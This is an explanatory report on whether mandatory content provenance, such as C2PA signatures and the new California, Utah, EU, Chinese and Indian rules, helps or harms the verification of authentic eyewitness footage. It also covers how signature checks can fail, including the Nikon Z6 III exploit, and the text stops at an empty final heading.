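# Will mandatory content provenance help or harm the verification of authentic evidence?

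## What is content provenance, and what is the disagreement about?

Content provenance is information about where a digital file came from and what people have done to it since. For a photograph or video, it can be just a date stored in the file or a chain of cryptographic signatures that begins inside the camera. Signatures have attracted money and legislation in recent years because software can now make convincing footage of events that never happened, and a camera's signature is one way to tell real footage from fake. Much of the dispute is about what happens to genuine footage that lacks a signature.

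Supporters start with an honest witness who has filmed something that a powerful person would like to deny. The easiest denial is now "that's AI". If her phone signed the recording as she made it, anyone can check the signature, so she can answer without a reputation or a hired expert. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body that writes the main technical standard, gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest. In this example, an organisation removes the defender's identity from the signed file, and the intact provenance record improves the odds that a court will admit the footage. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that as AI-generated content multiplies, the priority must be "certifying reality itself".

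Critics accept most of that but worry about people whose recordings are unsigned. In *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, asked what would happen to those who cannot or do not want to produce a mark of authenticity if people come to expect one on every recording. On this view, a missing signature means nothing while hardly anyone signs, but starts to look like an admission of fakery once most phones sign recordings. The people without signatures tend to have older phones, poor connections, or good reason not to carry a verification app past a checkpoint. WITNESS pointed to a company that was building authentication into American police body cameras, which would let officers authenticate their footage without giving the protesters facing them the same ability.

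Both claims can be true. Signing could help witnesses who sign and hurt those who don't. Whether a mandate helps or harms overall would then depend on how many witnesses are in each group and who they are.

### One video, from phone to news site

Suppose a woman called Nadia films from her window as soldiers fire into a crowd. Her phone's camera app follows the C2PA standard.

When she stops recording, the phone computes a hash of the file, which is a short string of fixed length that a public formula produces from the file's contents. The common formula SHA-256 gives 64 characters whether the video lasts three seconds or three hours. Changing a single bit of the video produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. A hash alone proves little, because anyone who doctors the video can compute a new hash for the doctored version.

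The digital signature closes that gap. The phone holds a pair of mathematically linked keys: a private key, which stays locked in a security chip, and a public key, which anyone may have. Writing H for the hash formula, the basic scheme is

signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

and a person who later receives the file computes H(file) again and runs

Verify(public key, H(file), signature).

The check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key.

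A forger can also make a key pair, so the person checking needs some reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real phone. A certificate provides one. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that ties the key to a particular kind of software or device. C2PA maintains a list of the authorities whose certificates count, much as web browsers do for secure websites. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google issues certificates on its Pixel 10 phones. Google's authority first uses the phone's security chip to check that the phone is genuine, that it started up securely and that the request comes from a registered app. The authority does not learn who owns the phone. Each key signs only one image, so nobody can use the keys to link a picture Nadia posts under her own name to one she posts anonymously.

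All of this travels in a manifest, the signed bundle that C2PA attaches to the file. C2PA (2025) describes three parts of a manifest. Assertions are the individual statements, and two are compulsory. One records what happened to the file ("created", "edited"), and the other is a "hard binding", a hash that ties the manifest to this file. The claim lists hashes of the assertions, and the claim signature signs the claim. If someone changes a pixel of Nadia's video, the file no longer matches the hard binding, and if they change only the recorded time, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. The manifest also needs a trusted timestamp to show that it was signed before the certificate expired. Phones usually fetch one over the internet. The Pixel 10 can produce its own from a protected clock when it is offline, and C2PA also lets people add a timestamp later if the certificate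 is still valid.

Nadia sends the video to a reporter, who trims it and blurs a child's face. If the reporter's editing software supports the standard, it checks Nadia's manifest, records the result, lists her video as an "ingredient" and signs a new manifest for the edited version. Readers of the news site can check the edited version themselves, but they usually have to rely on the software's record of the original because the published file doesn't contain the original's data. If every check passes, the site or browser can show an authenticity mark, such as a badge indicating that the video came from a camera. But if a messaging app discards the manifest along the way, viewers receive a recording with nothing in it to show that it was ever signed.

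### Provenance, authenticity and truth

If Nadia had hired actors to stage the shooting, her phone would have signed that video exactly as it signed the real one. The signature would also still verify if a stranger reposted the real video with a caption naming another city. The time and place in the manifest might show that the caption is wrong, if Nadia let the phone record them and someone checks them.

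A valid signature is evidence about a file's history, but it does not prove that a recording is authentic, meaning that a person really captured it at the event it is said to show and nobody has materially altered it since. (C2PA's glossary uses "authenticity" more narrowly, for facts that software can verify as free from tampering.) Even when a recording is authentic, the event may not mean what the caption implies. C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true, and Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who designed a signing camera, acknowledged in the abstract of *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993) that people would always be able to lie with false perspective and misleading captions. An unsigned recording can also be authentic, and nearly all existing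 footage is unsigned.

Public discussion often runs signing together with several other techniques:

- Signed metadata is what Nadia's phone produced: information about the file under a cryptographic signature, so that tampering becomes visible.
- Ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera model in a photo's Exif fields, has no signature. Anyone can edit it.
- A watermark is a signal inside the picture or sound itself, usually too faint to notice, which can survive changes that strip metadata away. Google's SynthID is the best-known example for AI output; Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 billion images and videos.
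- A fingerprint adds nothing to the file. Software computes a "soft" hash from what the file looks or sounds like, so that near-copies give the same result, and searches a database for a match.
- An AI detector works without any record from the moment of creation. It estimates from the content alone whether a machine made it, and it can be wrong in both directions.

The techniques can work together. In C2PA's design, if a file has lost its manifest, a checking tool can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy.

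### The liar's dividend

Critics and supporters both worry about what the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), which is the benefit that deepfakes give to people who deny things that did happen. Most of the harms they surveyed come from persuading people that something happened when it did not. Someone who wants to deny a real event can produce a doctored recording that contradicts the genuine one, but this is risky because somebody may expose it. The person can also simply call the genuine recording a deepfake, and a public that has learned about deepfakes is ready to believe it. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows as efforts to warn people about fakes succeed.

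A case from Minneapolis in early 2026 shows how little someone may need to deny authentic evidence. Bystanders' videos of shootings by federal immigration agents contradicted official statements and forced a political response. After agents killed a resident, Alex Pretti, an AI-enhanced image that was sharper and more dramatic than the real footage it was made from also spread. According to WITNESS (2026), people used the image to discredit the authentic evidence. "You just need to cast doubt," said Sam Gregory, the organisation's executive director. The genuine videos still prevailed, and a single case cannot show how often such denials work.

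Signing could both weaken and strengthen the liar's dividend. It gives Nadia a way to answer the charge of fakery, but it also gives the accused a new way to cast doubt on every witness whose evidence is unsigned. Google's reasons for signing camera photos suggest how the second effect could arise. Lynch and Hanna reject labelling only AI content because people then wrongly assume that unlabelled content is real, which researchers call the "implied truth effect". They want instead to separate media that comes with verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't. Critics fear that viewers would then assume that anything without proof is fake. C2PA says that it does not intend a two-tier system, and that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. Yet its answer to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" begins with the word "Maybe".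 Experiments can test whether viewers do assume that media without credentials is fake.

### Where signing at capture came from

The idea long predates generative AI. Friedman's *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993), a patent application, describes a camera with a private key embedded in its processor and the public key on its housing. The camera hashes each picture and signs the hash, which is still the core of the method. Friedman was concerned about people altering pictures on personal computers. He also proposed recording the lens's focusing distance, to catch anyone who doctored a print and then photographed it with a trustworthy camera.

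Human rights groups took up the idea next. In late 2013 WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of developers, released an Android app called InformaCam. According to the Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*, the app attached the time and place to a recording, signed it with a signature unique to the device's camera sensor, and sent it encrypted to someone the user trusted. Gregory (2014), in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted*, argued that the next George Holliday, the bystander who filmed the police beating of Rodney King, would not have a human rights app on his phone, and that having one might mark him out as an activist. Gregory wanted phone makers to build an opt-in "eyewitness mode" into ordinary cameras. ProofMode, the lighter successor to InformaCam, was still a separate app, but it ran in the background and signed every photo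 and video. Its developer, n8fr8 (2017), explained in *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* that InformaCam was complex and that users had to remember to use it in a crisis.

Large companies entered the field in 2019 with two projects that C2PA traces its origins to. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times founded Project Origin to protect news from disinformation, and Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter. C2PA (2021) announced the merger of the projects' technical work in February 2021, with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as C2PA's founding members. In 2025 the Pixel 10 became the first phone line whose built-in camera signs every photo, and in May 2026 Google announced an extension to video.

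Gregory's mainstream feature now exists, though on the Pixel it is built in and users don't have to select it. WITNESS works on the standard through C2PA. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the organization's staff called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" while presenting a report on how governments and others could use the same technology for surveillance. The best-known critics are helping to build provenance technology, and their objection is to making it mandatory.

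### Four meanings of "mandatory"

Mandates can take several forms, which apply to different people. A law can require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, as the European Union, China, South Korea and California have done in various ways. Such a law doesn't apply to Nadia or her phone. Because some AI systems don't comply and marks can be removed, she also can't rely on the lack of a mark to show that her evidence is authentic.

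A law can also require manufacturers to build signing into cameras and phones, as California will from 2028. According to Young and colleagues, California's law requires manufacturers to offer signing as an option, so the person filming can decline it. How free she is to do so in practice depends on the default setting and on what people come to think of those who switch signing off.

Platforms are a third target of provenance mandates. From 2027, California will require large platforms to preserve and display provenance data. For a witness whose phone already signs its recordings, this may matter more than any change to the phone, because her audience can't use provenance data that a platform has discarded. The requirement would also show authenticity marks to very large audiences, in the same feeds as recordings that have none.

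The last form requires a signature from whoever offers a recording as evidence. A court would not admit an unsigned video, for example, or a newsroom would not run one. None of the laws that Young and colleagues list does this, but critics fear this outcome most, and it could come about without any law. An editor on deadline with two clips of the same event, only one of them signed, has an obvious reason to pick the signed one. WITNESS quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on this risk: "We need to make sure verification is a choice, not an obligation." It found in 2019 that developers meant their tools to be optional, but warned that this might not last if regulators or the public came to expect the signal.

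## What do the laws require?

Most provenance laws cover AI output but not cameras. California and Utah go further, requiring large platforms to show viewers the provenance of posted content from 2027 and manufacturers to build provenance features into new cameras and phones from 2028. None of the laws requires a recording to be signed before it can be published or believed.

### Marking what AI systems produce

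Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, passed in 2024, created California's AI Transparency Act. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 853 later delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. Becker's SB 1000 then rewrote the rules for AI companies, with immediate effect on 30 September 2026.

CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that publishes California's bills, gives the new text. Anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public in California can use must, as far as is technically feasible, put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that the system creates or alters. Cropping, resizing and colour changes do not count as alterations. SB 942 had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The mark, which the act calls a "latent disclosure", identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and must be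 permanent or extremely hard to remove. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads it. The act exempts some video games and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and only the state's Attorney General or a city's or county's lawyers can sue for it. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer any that leave out the mark.

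SB 1000 also removed a duty to offer users a visible AI label. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker cites the implied truth effect and the opposite risk, that viewers will distrust labelled content even when they have no reason to. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), the advocacy group that sponsored AB 853, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

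Other states have copied parts of the act. Connecticut, Utah and Washington passed laws on labelling AI content in 2026, according to Pluribus News (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) describes Washington's bill as based on California's, with a detection tool, an optional visible label and a hidden mark.

Abroad, the main laws also start from AI output.

| Law | Duty | Applies from | Main exceptions | Penalty |
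|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers mark output in machine-readable form; people who use AI to make deepfakes disclose it | 2 August 2026; marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 | Standard editing aids; systems that do not substantially alter the user's input; some law-enforcement uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China: labelling measures | AI services add visible and hidden labels; platforms check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 | A service may leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts the duty to label | Set by existing laws |
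| India: amended IT rules | AI tools label output and embed lasting metadata; large social platforms ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and check the answer | 20 February 2026 | Routine, good-faith editing | A platform can lose its legal immunity for what users post |

The European duty doesn't cover cameras. Its purpose, according to the European act's preamble, is to let people detect that content came from "an AI system and not a human" (quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). The preamble lists "cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity of content" as one of several techniques AI providers might use on their own output.

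A Code of Practice dated 10 June 2026 explains how companies can comply. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that negotiated the Code's marking rules say the rules cover "AI-generated and manipulated content" and align with California's act. The Code is also voluntary, so it could not require a camera maker to sign authentic recordings.

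The Chinese and Indian rules can cause authentic recordings to be labelled as AI-generated. A Chinese platform must tell viewers that an upload is suspected of being synthetic if it finds no label but detects traces of AI generation. In India, a large platform must label an upload as synthetic if its own checks indicate that it is, whatever the uploader declared. If a platform's software wrongly identified Nadia's video as AI-generated, the platform would have to put an AI label on it.

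### Showing provenance on platforms

California's platform duties start on 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), they apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines that had more than two million monthly users in the past year. A messaging service counts if a user can send something to more than 100 people at once, which seems to include apps with large group chats. The list does not include a newspaper's own website.

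Before these duties began, the Legislature revised them through another Wicks bill, AB 2713, but kept the same starting date. The bill started as a minor fix. AB 853 had let platforms comply by allowing users to download content with its provenance attached, and copyright owners worried that this would encourage piracy. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2713, also titled *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), describes amendments under which users would download only the provenance data, in a form that nobody can easily attach to unrelated content. The bill versions in CalMatters (2026) show that legislators dropped a proposal to raise the penalty to $5,500. The Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to none, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

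GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a bill-tracking page, has the final text. If Nadia posts her signed video on a large platform, the platform must:

- detect the provenance data;
- show clearly that a camera captured the video, and name the device;
- show whether the video has a digital signature;
- let viewers inspect the data, on the platform or through a link;
- not knowingly strip the data or the signature, as far as is technically feasible.

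Platforms now cannot strip provenance data from downloads as well as uploads, so an investigator who saves a copy of the video from the platform should get the signature with it. Platforms must also now detect provenance "associated with" a file, as well as data inside it. That wording seems to cover a manifest that is stored elsewhere and can be recovered through a watermark or fingerprint. Platforms can ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted standard, and they need not keep or display personal information.

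The display rule also matters for unsigned recordings, because the platform must make clear to viewers "whether" provenance data is attached to the content. A platform could comply by marking only content that has the data. It could also read "whether" as requiring an explicit notice on everything else, such as "no provenance data available", which the text does not forbid. Either design could strengthen the critics' fear about unsigned recordings. The Legislature acted on Becker's similar worry about AI labels and, on the same day, confirmed the display of camera provenance.

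Utah's H.B. 276 imposes similar duties from the same date. It requires large platforms to "detect, disclose, and preserve" provenance data, according to the Utah Legislature's summary.

### Building provenance into cameras and phones

California's rule for devices covers anything that records photographs, video or audio, including voice recorders. From 1 January 2028, manufacturers must give users the option to include a hidden mark in what they record, stating the manufacturer, the device and version, and the time and date. They must also embed such marks by default. Both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible and compliant with a widely adopted standard. The penalty is the same as for AI companies, so a single continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. A large phone maker could easily afford that, although a court might count each model or device as a separate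 violation.

Nadia can decline the mark. If a manufacturer must offer an "option" and must also embed the mark by default, the mark is presumably on until the user switches it off. TechNet, a technology trade group, also described the final bill as default-on "with opt-out functionality" in the *Floor Alert* it sent to legislators urging them to vote no.

An earlier version was much clearer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists what the May 2025 draft required of manufacturers:

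- an explicit way to opt out in the built-in camera app;
- a notice about the setting the first time someone records;
- an indicator whenever the device adds provenance data;
- access to the phone's secure hardware for other companies' apps.

By September, all of these provisions had been removed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) explains that the last amendments narrowed the bill, in part by removing several requirements on platforms and manufacturers. The cuts eased the burden on industry, but some of the removed provisions would have protected the person filming. Nadia can still refuse the mark, but her phone doesn't have to notify her that it is adding one. The bill also no longer gives separate apps such as ProofMode a legal right to use the hardware that makes signatures hard to forge.

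The statutory list of what the mark must reveal includes neither location nor name, so a manufacturer can comply without recording where Nadia stood or who she is. Becker's promise, in an August 2026 statement, of information about "when, where, and how" content originated therefore goes beyond what the law requires.

The wording leaves two larger uncertainties, one of which is which devices the duty covers. It applies to devices "first produced for sale in the state" from 2028. The word "first", which legislators added by amendment, suggests that the duty covers only new models. If so, a phone model launched in 2027 could stay on sale for years without complying. TechNet instead understood the rule to cover every new device manufactured after 2028. On either reading, phones that people already own are exempt.

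It is also unclear whether the mark must be a signature. The device section requires a latent disclosure but never mentions signing. Cameras have written the maker, model and time into Exif fields for decades, and the Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that devices had embedded "certain latent disclosures" for years. AI companies' marks must be extremely hard to remove, but the device section contains no such standard, so a manufacturer could argue that ordinary, editable metadata already complies. The bill's supporters clearly intended something stronger, since they spoke of C2PA, and legislative staff cited Nikon and Leica cameras that can embed secure provenance. But the text doesn't guarantee that every new phone sold in California in 2028 will sign its recordings.

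Utah followed with its Digital Content Provenance Standards Act, part of H.B. 276, which the governor signed on 24 March 2026. Its rule for capture devices also starts on 1 January 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations for capture device manufacturer requirements enters into force*. The mark must identify the manufacturer or provide "sufficient digital signatures", and must give the date and time. Like California's rule, Utah's applies only where marking is technically feasible and complies with a widely adopted standard. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can impose up to $5,000 for each violation of an order. Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions no option for the user.

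In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (2026). The bill would set requirements for device makers as well as large platforms and AI companies, with civil penalties for violations.

Manufacturers rarely want to build a separate phone for one state, so a feature that California requires could become standard elsewhere. But companies have no obligation to switch it on in phones they sell in, say, Sudan or Myanmar.

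### The argument over AB 853

Wicks's first California bill on this, AB 3211, would have required recording devices to offer provenance. It reached the Senate floor in 2024 but did not pass. Her second attempt passed the Assembly 58 to 2 in June 2025 and became law that October.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the supporters' plan in three steps: label everything that AI generates as "fake", label everything that recording devices produce as "real", and make platforms show the labels. SB 942 already covered the first step, and AB 853 would add the other two. CITED argued that the public could then easily tell human-made content from AI output. Consumer Reports, which supported the bill, added that it would speed up the adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA's. Truepic, one of C2PA's founding companies,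 also backed the bill.

The committee wanted to regulate cameras because few companies make cameras and phones, which makes a duty on those companies easier to enforce. AI tools are harder to regulate because open-source code keeps making them easier to get. This is a good argument for starting with cameras, but the word "real" is harder to defend, since cameras also sign staged scenes. The committee also expected the laws to allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial", but a genuine recording without a mark fits neither category.

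Industry's main objection was that the technology wasn't ready. In April 2025 TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said only a handful of devices could add provenance by default, and they knew of no video camera that could. They proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one product with the feature, so that people who didn't want it wouldn't have to pay for it. They also wanted an exemption for devices sold to businesses. They warned that fringe platforms would ignore the rules while large ones bore the cost, and said the bill was unclear about content embedded from other sites.

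The Consumer Technology Association, which has published its own provenance standard, argued that legislating before the industry had agreed on tools "risks freezing innovation in place". In a later floor alert, TechNet predicted higher prices "with little demonstrated benefit" and complained that the September amendments had added obligations without time for discussion.

The opponents won several concessions. Wicks agreed to delay the device rules by two years, and the final text includes the limits based on technical feasibility and established standards. Legislators also dropped a proposed ban on software designed mainly to remove the marks.

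The objection about readiness is now much weaker. In April 2025 the Assembly committee could find no smartphone that embedded provenance in its recordings, but the Pixel 10 did so within months. Some makers of voice recorders or cheap phones may still be unable to do the same at a reasonable price, though the opponents' letters do not estimate the cost. Their objection about benefit is also unresolved, because it depends on how viewers respond to the marks.

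The people most likely to lose from the law were hardly mentioned in this argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the liar's dividend, but only as a danger created by convincing fakes. In the arguments the committees quoted, neither side considered what happens to authentic recordings that stay unsigned. One civil liberties group, California Civil Liberties Advocacy, opposed the bill, but the analyses do not give its reasons.

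### Requiring a signature to publish or be believed

None of these laws requires a recording to be signed before someone posts it, a newsroom runs it or anyone relies on it. In California, platforms must show provenance where it exists and may still carry content without it. India comes closest to setting a condition for posting, since users of large platforms must declare whether their uploads are synthetic, but they can do so from any phone and without a signature. These laws also don't change the rules of evidence that courts use to decide what to admit.

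The laws do not protect unsigned recordings either. California's act does not stop a platform from ranking signed videos above unsigned ones, or from attaching a warning to a video that has no provenance data.

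## What does a valid signature prove, and how can it fail?

If Nadia's video reaches a newsroom with its manifest intact, an editor can open it in a checking tool and get a result almost immediately. The result depends on four checks, each of which can fail. Even when a check passes, it supports a narrower conclusion than an authenticity mark might suggest.

### The four checks

Under C2PA's specification, a verification tool first looks for a manifest inside the file, then, if it finds none, elsewhere, such as at a web address stored in the file's ordinary metadata. Finding a manifest shows only that somebody attached one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a missing manifest leaves the file's origin unresolved. The phone may never have signed the video, or a platform may have discarded the manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that its design does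 not protect against the complete removal of a manifest.

The tool then checks the signature. It follows the chain of certificates from the phone's key to an authority on the trust list, and tests whether that key produced the signature. It also rejects the manifest if someone has changed an assertion or added one that the claim doesn't list. A pass shows that a key certified for a particular kind of device or software signed exactly these statements. But the statements may be false. If someone had tampered with the phone's camera software before Nadia filmed, the signature would still verify.

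The third check concerns time. Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one early, for instance if someone steals the key. To get a trusted timestamp, the signing software sends a hash to an outside authority, which signs it together with the current time. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. If the stamped time falls within the certificate's validity period, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires. Without a usable timestamp, the tool checks the certificate against today's date, so a genuine signature fails once the certificate expires. A valid timestamp shows that the signature existed by the stamped time, which may be well after the filming.

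The tool can check whether the certificate has been revoked by reading a status report that the signing software stored in the manifest. If there isn't one, the tool can query the issuer online, but C2PA makes this query optional because an observer could learn from it which file someone is examining. A tool that skips the query records this and continues. A pass at this stage can therefore mean either that the certificate was in good standing or that the tool didn't check revocation.

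Finally, the tool recomputes the hash of the video and compares it with the hard binding. A match shows that nobody has changed the hashed parts of the file since the phone signed it. The hash never covers the manifest, which has its own protection, and signing software may leave out other parts, such as ordinary metadata. The tool must note any other parts left out but doesn't have to fail the file because of them.

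If the video passes every check, the editor can reject the common accusation that someone altered the pictures between the phone and the newsroom. She still has to decide whether to trust the phone, and she doesn't yet know what was in front of the lens.

### When the manifest is missing or contradicted

Many files will reach an editor without a usable manifest. In their January 2026 study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues worked out what a tool could conclude if it could also check a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed close to ideal conditions, in which a secure cloud service makes and signs the file, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and links both to a stored copy of the manifest. The manifest check then has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. For example, a watermark might be readable but lead to a manifest whose hash doesn't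 match the file. Allowing for attacks and errors, the team listed 60 combinations of results.

Only 20 of these combinations give high confidence. In 16 of them, the manifest is present and its hash matches the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file exactly. A fingerprint never produces high confidence without one of these matches, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

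Twenty out of 60 is a count of possible cases and doesn't measure how often each will occur. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result on any of the three checks until C2PA is more common.

The second scenario also gives Nadia only limited help. Suppose her phone had added a watermark, and a platform then discarded the manifest and compressed the video. The watermark could still lead to her stored manifest, but the hashes would no longer match the compressed file, so the result would drop to low confidence. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the rest. Ordinary viewers would then see no authenticity mark on her video, although an investigator could compare it with the original.

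The list of 60 has no entry for a valid manifest that contradicts a readable watermark. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with this conflict. The valid manifests claimed a human author, while the pixels carried a watermark identifying them as AI output. Under the Microsoft procedure, a tool that finds a valid manifest need not check for a watermark, so it would miss the conflict. Tools can avoid this by running both checks every time and reporting any disagreement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate.

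### Why offline cameras are harder to trust

All of that assumed a secure cloud service, but witnesses film with phones and cameras. Young and colleagues found that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" when a conventional offline device adds the provenance. The owner of a camera or laptop may be the attacker, whereas a company that signs files on its own servers employs administrators who want the service to work honestly.

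On most personal computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. A security chip can stop her from copying the private key, but does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to sign something false. The signature would still be valid when a tool later checked the file, even though the manifest was false.

Secure hardware can narrow this gap. A secure enclave, a protected area that even the device's owner cannot easily change, can assemble and sign the manifest. Designers also have to protect the route from the sensor to the enclave, or someone could feed in a false picture. Phones are fairly well suited to this because Android and iOS can detect that an owner has removed the system's restrictions and can prove to a remote server that the signing software is unmodified. Some expensive cameras have secure chips. Cheap cameras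 are the bigger problem, and California's device rule will cover them too.

Young and colleagues have a related worry about California's platform rule, which could extend to unsigned Exif data. Someone could put yesterday's date on a photograph of an old massacre, and platforms might show that date to viewers as provenance. They want platforms to distinguish secure from insecure data, and they want secure offline signing to be widely available because people in dangerous situations often cannot use an online service or would be unwise to.

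### The Nikon Z6 III

Even an expensive camera made for professionals can sign a fake image. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III sign photographs under the C2PA standard, the first Nikon product to do so. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6 III, soon got it to sign a picture that another, uncertified camera had taken. In multiple exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one, the Z6 III would include an unsigned picture and then sign the result. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

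The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. In the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

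Nikon then emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told them that their photographs' credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, but revoking a certificate affects every picture signed under it, whether genuine or fake. The early users' genuine photographs therefore lost their proof along with the fake pug picture.

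The revocation made no difference for many viewers because, as Horshack found, the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When he forced the check, the tools rejected his fakes. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to turn the check on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. The German technology site heise online reported in its *Photo news* that other checking sites also still accepted the falsified images.

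*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025, some weeks after Nikon's email. According to the paper, more than six months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool and another tool, Verifieddit, still gave conflicting results for the signature on the AI image. Inspect reported it as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. C2PA had certified both tools as conforming to its standard, and neither mentioned the revocation.

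Horshack told the public what he had found and wrote on the pug picture that his Nikon had signed it. Someone who wanted to deceive a newsroom would have kept quiet, and Nikon would have had no reason to revoke anything.

### Faults in the standard and its tools

Golaszewski works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the team includes an independent image analyst and a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, several checking tools and C2PA's certification scheme. They also did the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, modelling the steps mathematically and searching for ways the honest parties could end up believing different things.

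C2PA promises that tools following the standard can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three goals that it considers essential: the signer and the checking tool should have the same timestamp, different tools should give the same result, and tools should detect a change anywhere in the file. The team concluded that C2PA achieves none of these five goals.

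This verdict sounds broader than the individual findings. Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography "battle tested" and attribute the problems to how C2PA combines its parts. Much of the verdict follows from the optional revocation check alone. If tools accept revoked certificates, an attacker with a compromised key can forge everything. If the key has not been compromised, the hash will still fail to match when someone alters the pictures in Nadia's video. The team's other findings would damage her evidence in different ways.

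**Timestamps.** Someone can replace a signature's timestamp because the signed data doesn't refer to it. Checking tools then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement would normally make the signature look newer than it is. If Nadia's phone signed the video on the day of the shooting but the timestamp is from a month later, an official can suggest that she spent the month faking it. Her manifest may also contain a recording time that the signature does protect, but the editor would have to know which date to believe.

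**Location.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. The standard allows this so that people can later remove sensitive details without breaking the signature. The team changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and ProofMode's checking tool showed the false location without detecting the change. Someone could change the location in Nadia's video to another city in the same way and make an honest witness appear to be lying.

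A signed file can later fail verification because its certificate has expired. An image signed by the office of Arizona's Secretary of State in a pilot project passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A usable timestamp should prevent failures caused by expiry. Changes to the trust list are another risk for old files. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 in favour of a new official one, but promised that existing certificates would stay valid for "legacy support".

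**Certification.** C2PA's conformance programme certifies products based largely on what their makers report. According to the team, nobody examines the source code or tests how the products work.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is sound advice for anyone who would treat a single tool's result as conclusive. It is less convincing for an investigator who can catch some of these faults by running several tools, forcing the revocation check and comparing the manifest with other evidence, though most viewers will do none of this.

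### What C2PA has fixed, and what it could fix

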